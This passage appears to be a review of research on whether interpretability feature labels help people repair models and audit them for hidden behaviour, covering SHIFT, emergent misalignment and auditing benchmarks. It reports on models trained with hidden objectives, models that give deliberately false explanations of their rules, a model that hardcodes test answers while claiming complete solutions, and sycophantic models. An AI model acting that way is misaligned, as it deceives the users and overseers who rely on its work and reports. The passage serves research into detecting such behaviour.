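Patel and colleagues automated the reading and grouping with GPT-5 mini. It writes each label from five activating passages and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into supernodes, using their labels, the prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, then merges equivalent supernodes and drops irrelevant ones. This costs about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph and $0.60 for one with around 585 features.

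They compared the results with 15 hand-annotated graphs, on prompts about facts, grammar and arithmetic. A language model wrote a description of each supernode. A judge then used the description to pick which one of ten feature labels belonged to the supernode, and which five of ten texts activate its members.

| Grouping | Features grouped | Correct feature chosen | Correct texts chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
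| Human | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, 50 most influential features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, all features | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

Both tests are explanation scores applied to groups. They measure whether a group has a recognisable theme, but a group can have one without explaining the model's answer.

The feature test also favours the pipeline, because the judge reads labels much like those the pipeline used for sorting. Human annotators often use more context, such as the surrounding features in the graph, so they may group features whose labels look different. The test also takes its wrong options from ungrouped features, which differ between the two methods. The full pipeline tries to group every relevant feature, so many of those left over are for grammar and punctuation and are easy to rule out. People grouped only about 34 features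 per graph, so some of the wrong options in their test may have fitted the description. When the judge chose between texts instead of labels, human and automatic groups scored about the same.

A second experiment is closer to an analyst's task. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about other countries, and checked whether the pipeline found a supernode for the unnamed state or country. It did so for 97 prompts. Of the other three graphs, two had relevant features that the pipeline missed, and one had no relevant features. Setting the activations of the recovered supernodes to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely.

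The interventions make it unlikely that the pipeline invented these groups. But GPT-5 mini was given the prompt and the predicted answer, and it could presumably recall that Dallas is in Texas, so it could look for a Texas group from the start. The 97% recovery rate therefore doesn't measure how often labels would reveal an unexpected intermediate step. Measuring that would require prompts on which the traced model doesn't use the obvious intermediate steps.

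Patel and colleagues also searched for surprises by running the pipeline on 1,000 fragments of Wikipedia. GPT-5.4 rated the labeled graphs for interest, and the researchers reviewed ten by hand and found two interesting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and many features related to rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. When Gemma continued further, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead, though the features could also have been active because "North Fork" is usually the name of a river. To measure how much the labels improved the search, someone would have to review ten randomly chosen graphs as well.

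### Grouping features by what they do

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order by grouping features first and labeling the groups afterwards. It uses individual neurons instead of transcoder features, mostly in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Every neuron in the circuit gets a two-part attribution profile for each prompt in a dataset. The input part records how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output part records how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. The input part covers the whole prompt because nearby text often isn't enough to explain why a neuron is active. The eight preceding tokens explained activations well only in the first three layers.

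ADAG calculates the similarity of two neurons on a prompt as

$$s = \frac{2uv}{u+v},$$

where $u$ is the cosine similarity of the input parts and $v$ that of the output parts, with negative values set to zero. Suppose two neurons respond to the same tokens ($u = 0.9$) but push the output in opposite directions ($v = 0$). Their similarity is 0, whereas a simple average would give 0.45. A clustering algorithm then forms groups from the similarities averaged over prompts.

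For each group, a language model writes one description of the inputs and another of the outputs. Each description gets a simulation score for how well it predicts the group's profile. Arora and colleagues used these scores to compare the model's descriptions with an expert's on eight groups that people had chosen for the Dallas prompt. The average scores were almost equal for inputs (0.77 for the model and 0.78 for the expert), but the model did better on outputs (0.81 vs. 0.65). The model had an advantage because its scores were the best of 20 attempts. Both sets of descriptions covered the same groups, so the comparison tests the labels themselves, but it still measures them by explanation score.

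ADAG's own groups reproduced the known circuit. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the group "capital city first token" to zero changed its answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%, as if it had identified the state without the step of naming its capital. Setting "Dallas Texas" to zero reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Setting most other groups to zero had little effect.

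Some labels were less reliable guides. On a similar prompt with the answer "Atlanta", disabling a group labeled "not[direct capital answers]" should have made "Atlanta" more likely. Instead, its probability was 15.9%, compared with about 34% when Arora and colleagues disabled groups that had little effect. According to the group's longer description, it suppresses state names as well as capitals, and "Georgia" did become more likely. Another short label for the same group, "not[geography answers]", is consistent with this result. An analyst may therefore expect different results from an intervention depending on which short label they read.

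Arora and colleagues also looked for groups responsible for harmful medical advice, which Llama gave in 28% of its responses to one prompt. Disabling a group labeled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88%, as the label suggests. Disabling "medication safety deflection" lowered it to 0%, the opposite of what its label suggests. The label does fit the results across a larger set of prompts, where this group contributed more on prompts that produced harmful advice less often (a correlation of −0.57).

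A follow-up could test whether groups with better-scored descriptions respond more predictably to steering. The published comparisons don't show this, because the expert and the model described groups chosen by people, while the interventions used groups from ADAG's clustering.

### Changing the labels on one graph

Birardi and Paulo label features by their behaviour on a few prompts, called probes, that are related to the one under study. For the Dallas prompt, a language model wrote five probes, including "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Fixed rules then name most features after the word they peak on. If a later-layer feature peaks on words such as "is" or "the", the rules name it after the word it seems to predict. For example, one feature looks like a detector for "is" on the Dallas prompt alone, but on the probes it peaks on various words just before "capital", so its label is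 "Say (capital)".

The rules placed 458 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph into eight supernodes. Birardi and Paulo tested such groups by swapping the model's answers. To change the answer from one state's capital to another's, they suppressed features from the first state's graph and amplified features from the second's. They counted a swap as successful if the new answer appeared in the model's continuation.

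Swapping labeled features succeeded for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 4.2% for the most influential features and 0.7% for random ones. The 72.8% figure is based on the best result for each pair across several strengths and seven choices of labeled features, such as state and capital features without city features. Swapping state, capital and city features together at one fixed strength worked for only 31% of pairs. On other subjects, the best choices succeeded for between 18.9% (painters' first names) and 77.8% (book authors) of pairs.

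The Dallas graph also allows a more direct test of labels, because people have annotated it by hand. Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answers for 49 other states to "Austin". They suppressed features in the same way throughout and varied which Dallas features they amplified:

| Dallas features | States for which the swap worked (of 49) |
|---|---|
| Automatic groups and labels | 40 |
| Human groups and labels | 38 |
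| The human-chosen features with shuffled labels | 0 |
| The 100 most influential features, without labels | 6 |

The two sets of human-chosen features are identical, so only the labels differ. The labels determine which features the swap amplifies, so shuffling them makes it amplify the wrong ones. The shuffled swaps also used features with less total influence, but this probably isn't the main reason they failed, because the ten most influential features had far more influence and still worked for only three states.

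Of the experiments in the three studies, the one with shuffled labels comes closest to varying label quality while holding the graph fixed. But shuffled labels are much worse than those from any working pipeline, so the result shows that labels have to be roughly right, but not whether a label scoring 0.85 is more useful than one scoring 0.75. Birardi and Paulo did not report explanation scores for these labels, so the experiment can't show whether the scores would have predicted success.

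An earlier version of Birardi and Paulo's experiment gives a better idea of how much labels add. Its swaps used automatic labels to choose among the most influential features. With the top 100 features, this worked for 69% of states, compared with 12% when the swaps amplified all 100 without using labels. With the top 21, the figures were 63% and 6%. They dropped the labeled version because they wanted a baseline that relied on influence alone, but the difference is close to a measure of uplift because both versions had the same features available.

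Having seven features to try instead of one is unlikely to explain the gain alone, because the swaps with shuffled labels also had seven choices and never worked. A larger limitation is that a program selected the features by name. A human analyst without labels could have read the activating passages, so labels might help a person much less.

### When one label on a path is wrong

An analyst's explanation usually depends on several labels at once. If a path has three features and each label is right 80% of the time, all three are right only about 51% of the time, assuming errors are independent. An accuracy of 80% is realistic, since in one of Patel and colleagues' tests, a judge who saw a feature's activating passages and promoted tokens chose its label from ten options 79.9% of the time.

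Supernodes can reduce this risk. A supernode of five features would have mostly correct labels about 94% of the time, and all three supernodes would about 84% of the time. But grouping doesn't help when the labels share a mistake. If several features for "capital" in finance are active on the Dallas prompt, combining them produces a larger misleading node.

A labeling error is most serious in the middle of the path. The analyst can check "Dallas" against the prompt and "say Austin" against the answer, but neither mentions Texas. If the supernode labeled "Texas" actually represented large southern cities, the edges would look the same, but the path would no longer show two-step reasoning. An analyst who expects to find Texas may also read an ambiguous label as Texas.

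Interventions can reveal some labeling errors. In one swap, Birardi and Paulo amplified features labeled for the company Oculus to make the model name the company's founder, Palmer Luckey. The model instead produced "Rift", the company's headset, which suggests the features represented the product. In another swap, features labeled "Kansas" led the model to name Hutchinson instead of the state capital, Topeka.

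Removing the original answer is weak evidence for a label, however, because random features often do it too. At the default settings, swaps with random features removed the original answer for 83% of state pairs, compared with 93% for labeled features, and for books they removed it more often than labeled features did (88% vs. 64%). But random features produced the intended new answer in less than 5% of swaps for every subject. The label "Texas" could therefore be wrong even if disabling that group of features makes the answer "Austin" disappear. An analyst has much better reason to trust both labels if replacing the group with one labeled "California" makes the model answer "Sacramento".

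## Do labels help find and remove the cause of an error?

In the best-known demonstration, knowing what a model's features represent helped people repair an error. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, corrected a biased classifier by inspecting its most influential features and removing those irrelevant to its task. But they worked from examples rather than written labels. In several later studies, researchers chose features by numerical tests and interpreted them afterwards or not at all.

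### A classifier that relied on gender

The classifier reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. Marks and colleagues trained it on activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The training data therefore gave no indication of whether the classifier should predict profession or gender. When tested on equal numbers of men and women in each profession, it got the profession right for 61.9% of people, but its answers matched gender (professor for men, nurse for women) 87.4% of the time.

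Their repair method, SHIFT, starts by measuring how much each feature contributes to the classifier's answers. For a feature with activation $a$ on biography $x$, the effect of removing it is

$$IE = m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x),$$

where $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer. If setting the feature to zero lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the effect is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, which is much faster than rerunning the model for every feature, and kept the 67 features with the largest effects.

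They then inspected all 67 features by hand. For each one, they looked at the passages of general text that most activated it and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they removed it. One feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née", so they removed it. They kept another that was active on "nurse" and "RN". In total, they judged 55 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero.

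The table gives results on the balanced set. If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about half the time. The last column shows the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, such as male nurses.

| Method | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
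| SHIFT, then retraining on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier restricted to 20 profession keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

### What the person's judgement added

Causal ranking cut the number of features to 67, but it could not separate gender from profession, because both helped the classifier on the biased data. Removing 55 of the 67 at random would have left, on average, about ten irrelevant features and two relevant ones. Marks and colleagues did not test random removal, so we don't know exactly how much accuracy their judgement added. But they could not have learned from the ranking that gender was irrelevant.

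For the fourth row of the table, Marks and colleagues used balanced data to find and remove the 55 features in the circuit that contributed most to predicting gender. They call this a "skyline" because it uses information that the engineer is assumed not to have. SHIFT matched its overall accuracy and did better on the worst group, so a person's understanding of the features was at least as useful as the extra data. SHIFT therefore tests both the SAE and people's understanding of its features. Even if the SAE had separated gender from profession perfectly, a person who couldn't interpret its features would have had no basis for choosing which to remove.

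Comparing the two skylines shows the SAE's own contribution most clearly. Both used balanced data to choose what to remove, but removing SAE features gave an accuracy of 88.5%, compared with 75.5% for removing neurons. Marks and colleagues also planned to choose neurons by hand, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

A person can also supply knowledge without looking at any features. For the keyword classifier, the researchers listed 20 words related to the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and described each biography only by its similarity to those words. This classifier reached 83.3%. Inspecting features did about 5 percentage points better overall, and 8 points better for the worst group.

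These features were also unusually easy to understand. Human raters rated the 30 most influential ones 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability on average, compared with 52.8 for random features. Many detect gendered pronouns or names. An error that depends on subtler features would be a harder test of the labels.

Written labels might have worked nearly as well here, because each decision required only a rough idea of the feature. For example, EleutherAI's explainer labeled one feature as function words and punctuation, although it promotes "she" and "her". Someone using that label to judge whether the feature is relevant to profession would still correctly remove it, but for the wrong reason. A label with a higher explanation score improves the repair only if it changes which features are removed. A vague label can also do harm despite a good score. If the nursing feature were labeled "words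 common in biographies", an engineer might wrongly remove it.

Judging features from their strongest examples is also risky. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), 92% of the labels checked by hand described the feature's strongest examples at least partly, but such labels did not reliably describe how the feature behaved on other inputs. Marks and colleagues used examples from general text to judge how features would behave in biographies. The results on the balanced set show that this worked, but an engineer without balanced data could not confirm it in this way.

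### Replacing the person with a model or a probe

Inspecting features by hand is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs, so *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. For each influential feature, the model was given five activating passages and the five tokens that the feature most promotes, and it rated the feature's relevance to each concept from 0 to 4. The features to remove were those it rated as unrelated to the intended concept.

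Before giving a rating, the judge is prompted to summarize the passages in one sentence and the promoted tokens in another. These summaries are close to an input label and an output label, but the judge can still see the evidence when it decides. To test the labels themselves, a second judge would have to make the same decisions from the summaries alone.

Karvonen and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with their own on 60 examples, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. After they revised the prompt, κ was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If chance agreement were 50%, these values would mean agreement on 72% and 79% of features. They had used the same examples to find the prompt's weaknesses, so agreement on new features may be lower.

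They scored each SAE by how much of the lost accuracy it recovered:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after removal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{biased}}$ is the accuracy of the biased classifier before the repair, and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. The original SHIFT result would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86, and the neuron skyline would score 0.44.

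The paper also introduced a version that needs no judge. It trains a second classifier (a probe) to predict the unwanted attribute, such as gender, and removes the features that contribute most to the probe's predictions. Scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81 across SAEs, so dropping the judge changes the ranking of SAEs only moderately. The judge could still help someone repair a particular classifier, because good judgement could raise every score without changing the ranking.

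SAEBench uses the version without a judge and calls it "spurious correlation removal". *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes the current procedure, which does not retrain the biased classifier after the removal and adds back the SAE's reconstruction error so that only the chosen features change. The benchmark is fast and repeatable, but it assumes that the engineer already knows the cause of the error and has data annotated for it, while SHIFT was designed for engineers without such data.

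The repair being tested can also be the reverse of the one an engineer would want. Classifiers built on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession, so Karvonen and colleagues removed profession features to make the classifiers better at predicting gender. For professors and nurses, accuracy on gender rose from 64% to 83% in the best result. This is still a reasonable test of whether an SAE separates two concepts.

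*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measures explanation scores and bias removal on the same SAEs, so the two can be compared at the level of whole SAEs. As SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, explanation scores generally rose, while bias removal got worse for most architectures.

The proposed reason for the decline is that larger SAEs split broad features into narrower ones. A single feature for references to women might become separate features for pronouns, first names and family roles. Each narrow feature is easier to describe, but an engineer has to find all of them to remove the concept. The decline persisted across different numbers of removed features, so it was not simply due to removing the same number from a larger SAE. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns features at several levels of detail at once and generally improved with size.

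### The dispute over sparse probes

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) reported that SAEs had done poorly on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. The team trained probes to do this from the activations of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Some probes used the full activations, and others used only one or a few SAE features. The team expected the SAE-feature probes to work better on unfamiliar data, because a probe with few inputs has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns.

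A probe on the full activations was almost perfect, even on new datasets and on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that it had not seen in training. The best single SAE feature did worse. Probes with five or more features came close on familiar data but did less well on new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. These results, along with disappointing ones on steering and on removing knowledge from models, led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

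Marks replied that the experiment did not test what he valued in SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise better. He thought a fair test would have a person use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a probe may use, as SHIFT does. His distinction is correct for labels, because the DeepMind probes used features chosen by statistical criteria, and their accuracy did not depend on anyone knowing what the features meant.

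A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so ordinary probes succeeding where SAEs fail still counts against SAEs. This is a fair point about whether to invest in SAEs, but it doesn't show whether a person with labels would have chosen better features than the statistical criteria did.

Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, without any SAE. He said this made the task easier than he had thought and lowered his confidence that SHIFT would work on more complicated biases. It also means that labels could help less here, since an engineer who knows that gender is the problem can delete "he" and "she" without reading about features. Deleting words would help less against a cue spread across the wording of a text.

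Marks still thinks that interpretability has an advantage when people know about an unwanted cue but have no data that separates it from the intended one. Another commenter doubted that people would often lack such data if they put as much effort into creating it as they put into interpretability. The disagreement is partly about effort, and the classifier experiment did not measure how long either approach takes.

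### Finding a cause that nobody suspected

Marks was unsure whether interpretability helps to discover biases, as opposed to removing known ones, but the DeepMind team used it to discover one in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones appeared to detect question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful requests were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions instead of harm. The team standardised the formatting before running their main comparison.

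The team found this feature by statistical ranking, but someone had to understand it to see that it revealed a flaw in the data. A short label such as "question marks" would have been enough for that. The discovery also complicates the negative result. The team had in effect used human understanding to block a misleading cue, but they did it by cleaning the data, which helped the ordinary probes as well.

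Even here, it is unclear how much the SAE helped. Smith and colleagues say that if they had used only linear probes, they might never have noticed the problem unless they had inspected the data by hand. But they also cite other researchers who found similar flaws by reading the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe. That method still relies on human interpretation, but not of SAE features.

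*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that ranks features by the mistakes a classifier makes when they are active. For a news classifier, a user can look up which features have the largest share of technology articles misclassified as business. The tool then shows example snippets, but no written labels. The ranking is based on correlation, so a top-ranked feature may only mark articles that are hard to classify, without causing the error.

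Five PhD students who work on interpretability or explainability tried the tool for 30 minutes each. They found the rankings helpful but the snippets often too short. They sometimes could not tell whether the classifier was wrong or the article had been filed under the wrong topic. Some features also behaved differently when the students pasted a snippet back into the tool, because words outside the snippet had affected the activation. Three students wanted to search for features by the tokens that activate them, and labels would make that search easier. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether anyone fixed an error, so it shows what users want from a debugging tool but not how much the tool helps them.

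### Features found by comparing models

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in a narrow area, such as car maintenance, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, a more serious error known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for features that could explain the change, without using labels to find its cause.

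The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and ranked the 2.1 million features of an SAE by how much fine-tuning increased their average activation. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and graded its answers for misalignment. After adjusting the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, they kept the ten features with the strongest effects. Amplifying these features made the original model misaligned, and steering against them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

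The researchers interpreted the ten features only after selecting them, so the labels played no part in the selection. For the interpretation, they used activating passages, labels written by OpenAI's o3 model and the tokens that each feature promotes. They named the most effective feature "toxic persona". It ranked only tenth by activation, so the steering test gave information that the ranking did not.

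The label helped explain the error. It suggests that training on bad advice makes the model adopt a malicious character, which would account for why the damage spreads to unrelated topics. Some misaligned reasoning models also referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning, which fits this explanation. But the repair did not depend on the explanation. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples restored the model's behaviour, even when the examples were unrelated to the bad advice.

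OpenAI's team did not need labels because they could grade the behaviour they wanted to change, which let them test every candidate feature. This was not possible for the biased classifier, because its training data could not show whether removing a feature had made it fairer. The engineer with the refund chatbot can also test features, by counting improper promises, and would need labels only to shorten the list of features to test.

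*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a later study, did use labels to shorten the list. For each area of training, it started with the 200 features whose activation had risen most and the 200 whose activation had fallen most. The researchers then read the explanations and prioritized features on themes that earlier work had linked to misalignment, such as jailbreaks, toxic content, deception and mockery, along with features for refusal, safety advice or empathy that had become less active.

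Labels let researchers apply a finding from one model to another. Feature 10 in OpenAI's SAE won't have the same number in another SAE, but a researcher can look for a "toxic persona" in any labeled SAE. But a feature with a harmless-sounding label could still cause misalignment, and researchers who select features by label would tend to miss it. Also steering with the rejected features would show how often that happens, and how many useful features researchers find by label for each one they miss.

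## Do labels help auditors uncover hidden behaviour?

Labels sometimes give an auditor a useful lead, but in the largest test so far they added little overall, and tools that send the model a wide variety of prompts did much better. The studies in this section can show whether labels help, but not whether higher-scoring labels would help more, because none of them compares auditors' success with the explanation scores of the labels the auditors used.

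### How labels enter an auditing game

Someone debugging the refund chatbot starts from an error that people have noticed, but an auditor has to look for behaviour that nobody has reported, such as steering some customers towards worse offers. Auditing games measure how well auditors do this. People train a hidden behaviour into a model, so they know what it is and can check the auditors' answers.

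Labels can help an auditor in two ways. The auditor can run the model on ordinary prompts and read the labels of the active features, looking for any that seem out of place, such as "nationality" when a customer asks about opening hours. An auditor who already suspects something can instead search the labels for it and see which prompts activate the matching features. In both cases, the label is only a lead that the auditor still has to test by questioning the model.

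Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden objective was to please reward models, which stand in for human raters during training. It did what it had learned reward models rate highly, even if users would not want it, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Three of the four teams of people who audited the model found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, so they could use SAEs, while the fourth could only converse with the model.

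This result doesn't show how much the labels contributed. The successful teams also tried unusual prompts and searched the training data, which included documents describing the reward models' errors. A team could have discovered the objective by reading the data, without using an SAE. Comparing the successful teams with the fourth team doesn't separate the effect of the SAEs from that of the data, because that team had neither.

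Games with human auditors are also hard to repeat, since people can't play again once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language-model agent as the auditor, which let them run the same game thousands of times with different tools.

### Fifty-six models and a choice of tools

AuditBench has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts. Each behaviour has four versions, two that learned it from example conversations and two that learned it from documents describing it. In each pair, one version is less likely to confess to the behaviour.

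The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5. By default, it can set the model's instructions, send messages and hold long conversations. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeds if a judge model decides that any guess is correct. Sheshadri and colleagues compared this default agent with agents that each had one of 12 additional tools. They ran each agent 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per agent.

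The SAE tool gives the agent a fixed collection of labels, which the researchers prepared in several steps:

1. They ran the model on 50 general questions of the kind an investigator might ask.
2. At every token, they recorded the 50 most active features in one layer, using an SAE and labels that the company Goodfire had published for the original Llama model.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed features with labels about syntax or other low-level patterns.
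4. It then rated how well the remaining labels at each token fitted a common theme, and the researchers discarded tokens with ratings below 0.4.

The researchers chose the cutoff of 0.4 by testing how often the remaining labels pointed to the right behaviour in 12 of the models.

Some filtering is necessary because 50 labels per token would overwhelm the agent. But step 3 filters features by their labels, so it can remove an important feature that has a poor label, such as the gender feature that EleutherAI's explainer labeled as function words and punctuation. The tool also ranks features by how active they are, not by how much their activity has changed from the original model, which is the kind of comparison OpenAI's researchers used to find the "toxic persona" feature. Without that comparison, the agent has to work out which labels are unusual.

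The default agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a second language model to write up to 100 opening passages, which the audited model continues as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Two similar tools, which also generate many prompts automatically, reached 53.2% and 51.6%, and none of the three uses the model's internals.

SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. The five tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, the more forthcoming models that had learned from documents. But Sheshadri and colleagues credit activation oracles and one form of steering with the strongest results. On the models least likely to confess, the five tools lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

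The best tool's lead also depends on how the models learned their behaviour. The tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, probably because continuing plain text resembles that training. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and rarely confessed, no tool beat the default agent by more than 2.1 points. The results are therefore better evidence about which tools work on these models than about which would work on a model that learned its behaviour another way.

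### Two leads from labels

Labels helped most clearly with a model that expresses scepticism about regulating AI when someone brings up specific legislation. The default agent rarely raised the subject. The agent with the SAE tool saw labels about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and asked the model for its views on AI policy until the bias became clear.

| Tools | Successful runs on this model (of 16) |
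|---|---|
| Conversation only | 1 |
| SAE labels | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Automatically generated openings for the model's replies | 15 |
| Automatically generated text to continue | 15 |

If the labels had made no difference, the chance of an improvement at least this large would be less than 1%. However, Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case out of 56 models to show that SAEs can help. The model was also one of the 12 they had used to tune the filter, so the tool might do less well on a new model with a similar bias. The other tools in the table found the same behaviour more reliably.

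In the second case, the agent got a relevant label but still failed to uncover the behaviour. When this model gets an unsolvable programming problem, it writes code that just returns the expected answers to the test cases and presents this as a complete solution. One of the SAE labels was "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model was hardcoding answers.

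A label's topic was enough to expose the first behaviour but not the second. Anyone who asks the first model about AI legislation is likely to see its scepticism. Asking the second model about programming reveals its behaviour only if the problem is unsolvable, and the label doesn't include that condition. The label could perfectly describe when the feature is active, and so have a high explanation score, without helping the agent choose which test to run. Input labels can be poor guides to steering for a similar reason.

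### From evidence to a correct answer

A tool can produce relevant evidence without making the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

One problem is that agents don't use a tool enough, or use it badly. In two thirds of runs where the agent could ask the model to continue plain text but had to write the passages itself, it never did so. When it could choose the opening words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The automated versions of these tools do better because they generate many varied prompts for the agent.

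Extra information can also distract agents. Some agents received summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program that tests models in difficult scenarios. These agents sent the model only about a third as many prompts of their own as the default agent did, and half of them used those prompts to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. They found that the model deferred to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the default agent, but they found its concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Steering the model to be more honest was worse. The steered model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

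The third cause is that recognising evidence is easier than coming up with the right hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues give the programming model as an example. The same problem arose without labels, in a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents took it for flattery.

Only this third explanation has direct evidence from SAE labels. The SAE tool's poor results are less likely to come from the agent using it too little, because a single call returns all the labels and the agent doesn't have to write anything. Distraction is more plausible, since most labels will be unrelated to the hidden behaviour, but the examples of distraction come from other tools.

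The gap also affects how researchers should judge whether labels are useful. To develop their tools quickly, Sheshadri and colleagues told a judge model the true behaviour and asked whether each piece of output revealed it or pointed towards the right area. A judge that knows the behaviour can easily see that a label about competitive programming is relevant to hardcoding test cases, but an auditor sees the same label among many others and doesn't know which one matters. This test can rule out labels that contain no useful evidence, but labels that pass it may still not help an auditor.

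Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, so a more capable auditor might make better use of the labels. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how a tool presents its output may matter less as agents improve. A better comparison would give two agents the same features, one with the existing labels and the other with labels rewritten to suggest tests.

### Labels when the auditor can't ask questions

In AuditBench, the agent can ask the model as many questions as its token limit allows. If it finds the behaviour by asking questions, the labels can't help. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by giving every auditor the same ten examples of the model's decisions and no way to ask for more.

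The audited models are 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, trained to make yes-or-no decisions about buying cars, choosing films or enforcing a usage policy. Each decision involves ten pieces of information, such as a car's price, brand and condition, but the model's rule uses only one to four of them. The auditor, GPT-5.1, reads ten examples and the output of one interpretability tool, then writes down its guess at the rule. A second model applies the guessed rule to 90 new cases, and the auditor's score is how often the result matches the audited model's decision.

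Zhong and colleagues also controlled how much an auditor could learn from the model's own explanations. A third of the models explain their rule correctly, a third were not trained to explain it, and a third confidently describe a different rule. Without this control, a tool could seem useful even if it only provided information that the auditor could have got by asking the model.

They express the point as a limit on what an ideal auditor could gain from a tool:

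$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D,V,X)}.$$

$\mathrm{Acc}^*$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. $D$ is the set of example decisions, $V$ is the model's explanation, and $W$ is the tool's output. $I$ measures how much $W$ adds to what the auditor already knows about the model's decision $Y$ on a new case $X$. If $W$ adds nothing, an ideal auditor gains nothing. A little information can still allow a noticeable gain, since a five-point increase in percentage accuracy requires at least 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the information in a coin flip. The gain can't be negative, because an ideal auditor would ignore an unhelpful tool. Real auditors don't always ignore such tools, as the distracted agents in AuditBench show.

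The table gives the average percentage of new cases that the auditors predicted correctly, with margins of error of a little over two points.

| Extra information for the auditor | Model doesn't explain | Correct explanations | Wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| SAE features with labels | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
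| Attribution graph with labels | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

Only the last two methods consistently helped. They estimate how much each piece of information affects the model's decision, and neither uses labels. The SAE features came with labels from Neuronpedia but made no clear difference, and four other ways of selecting features did no better. The labeled attribution graphs didn't help either.

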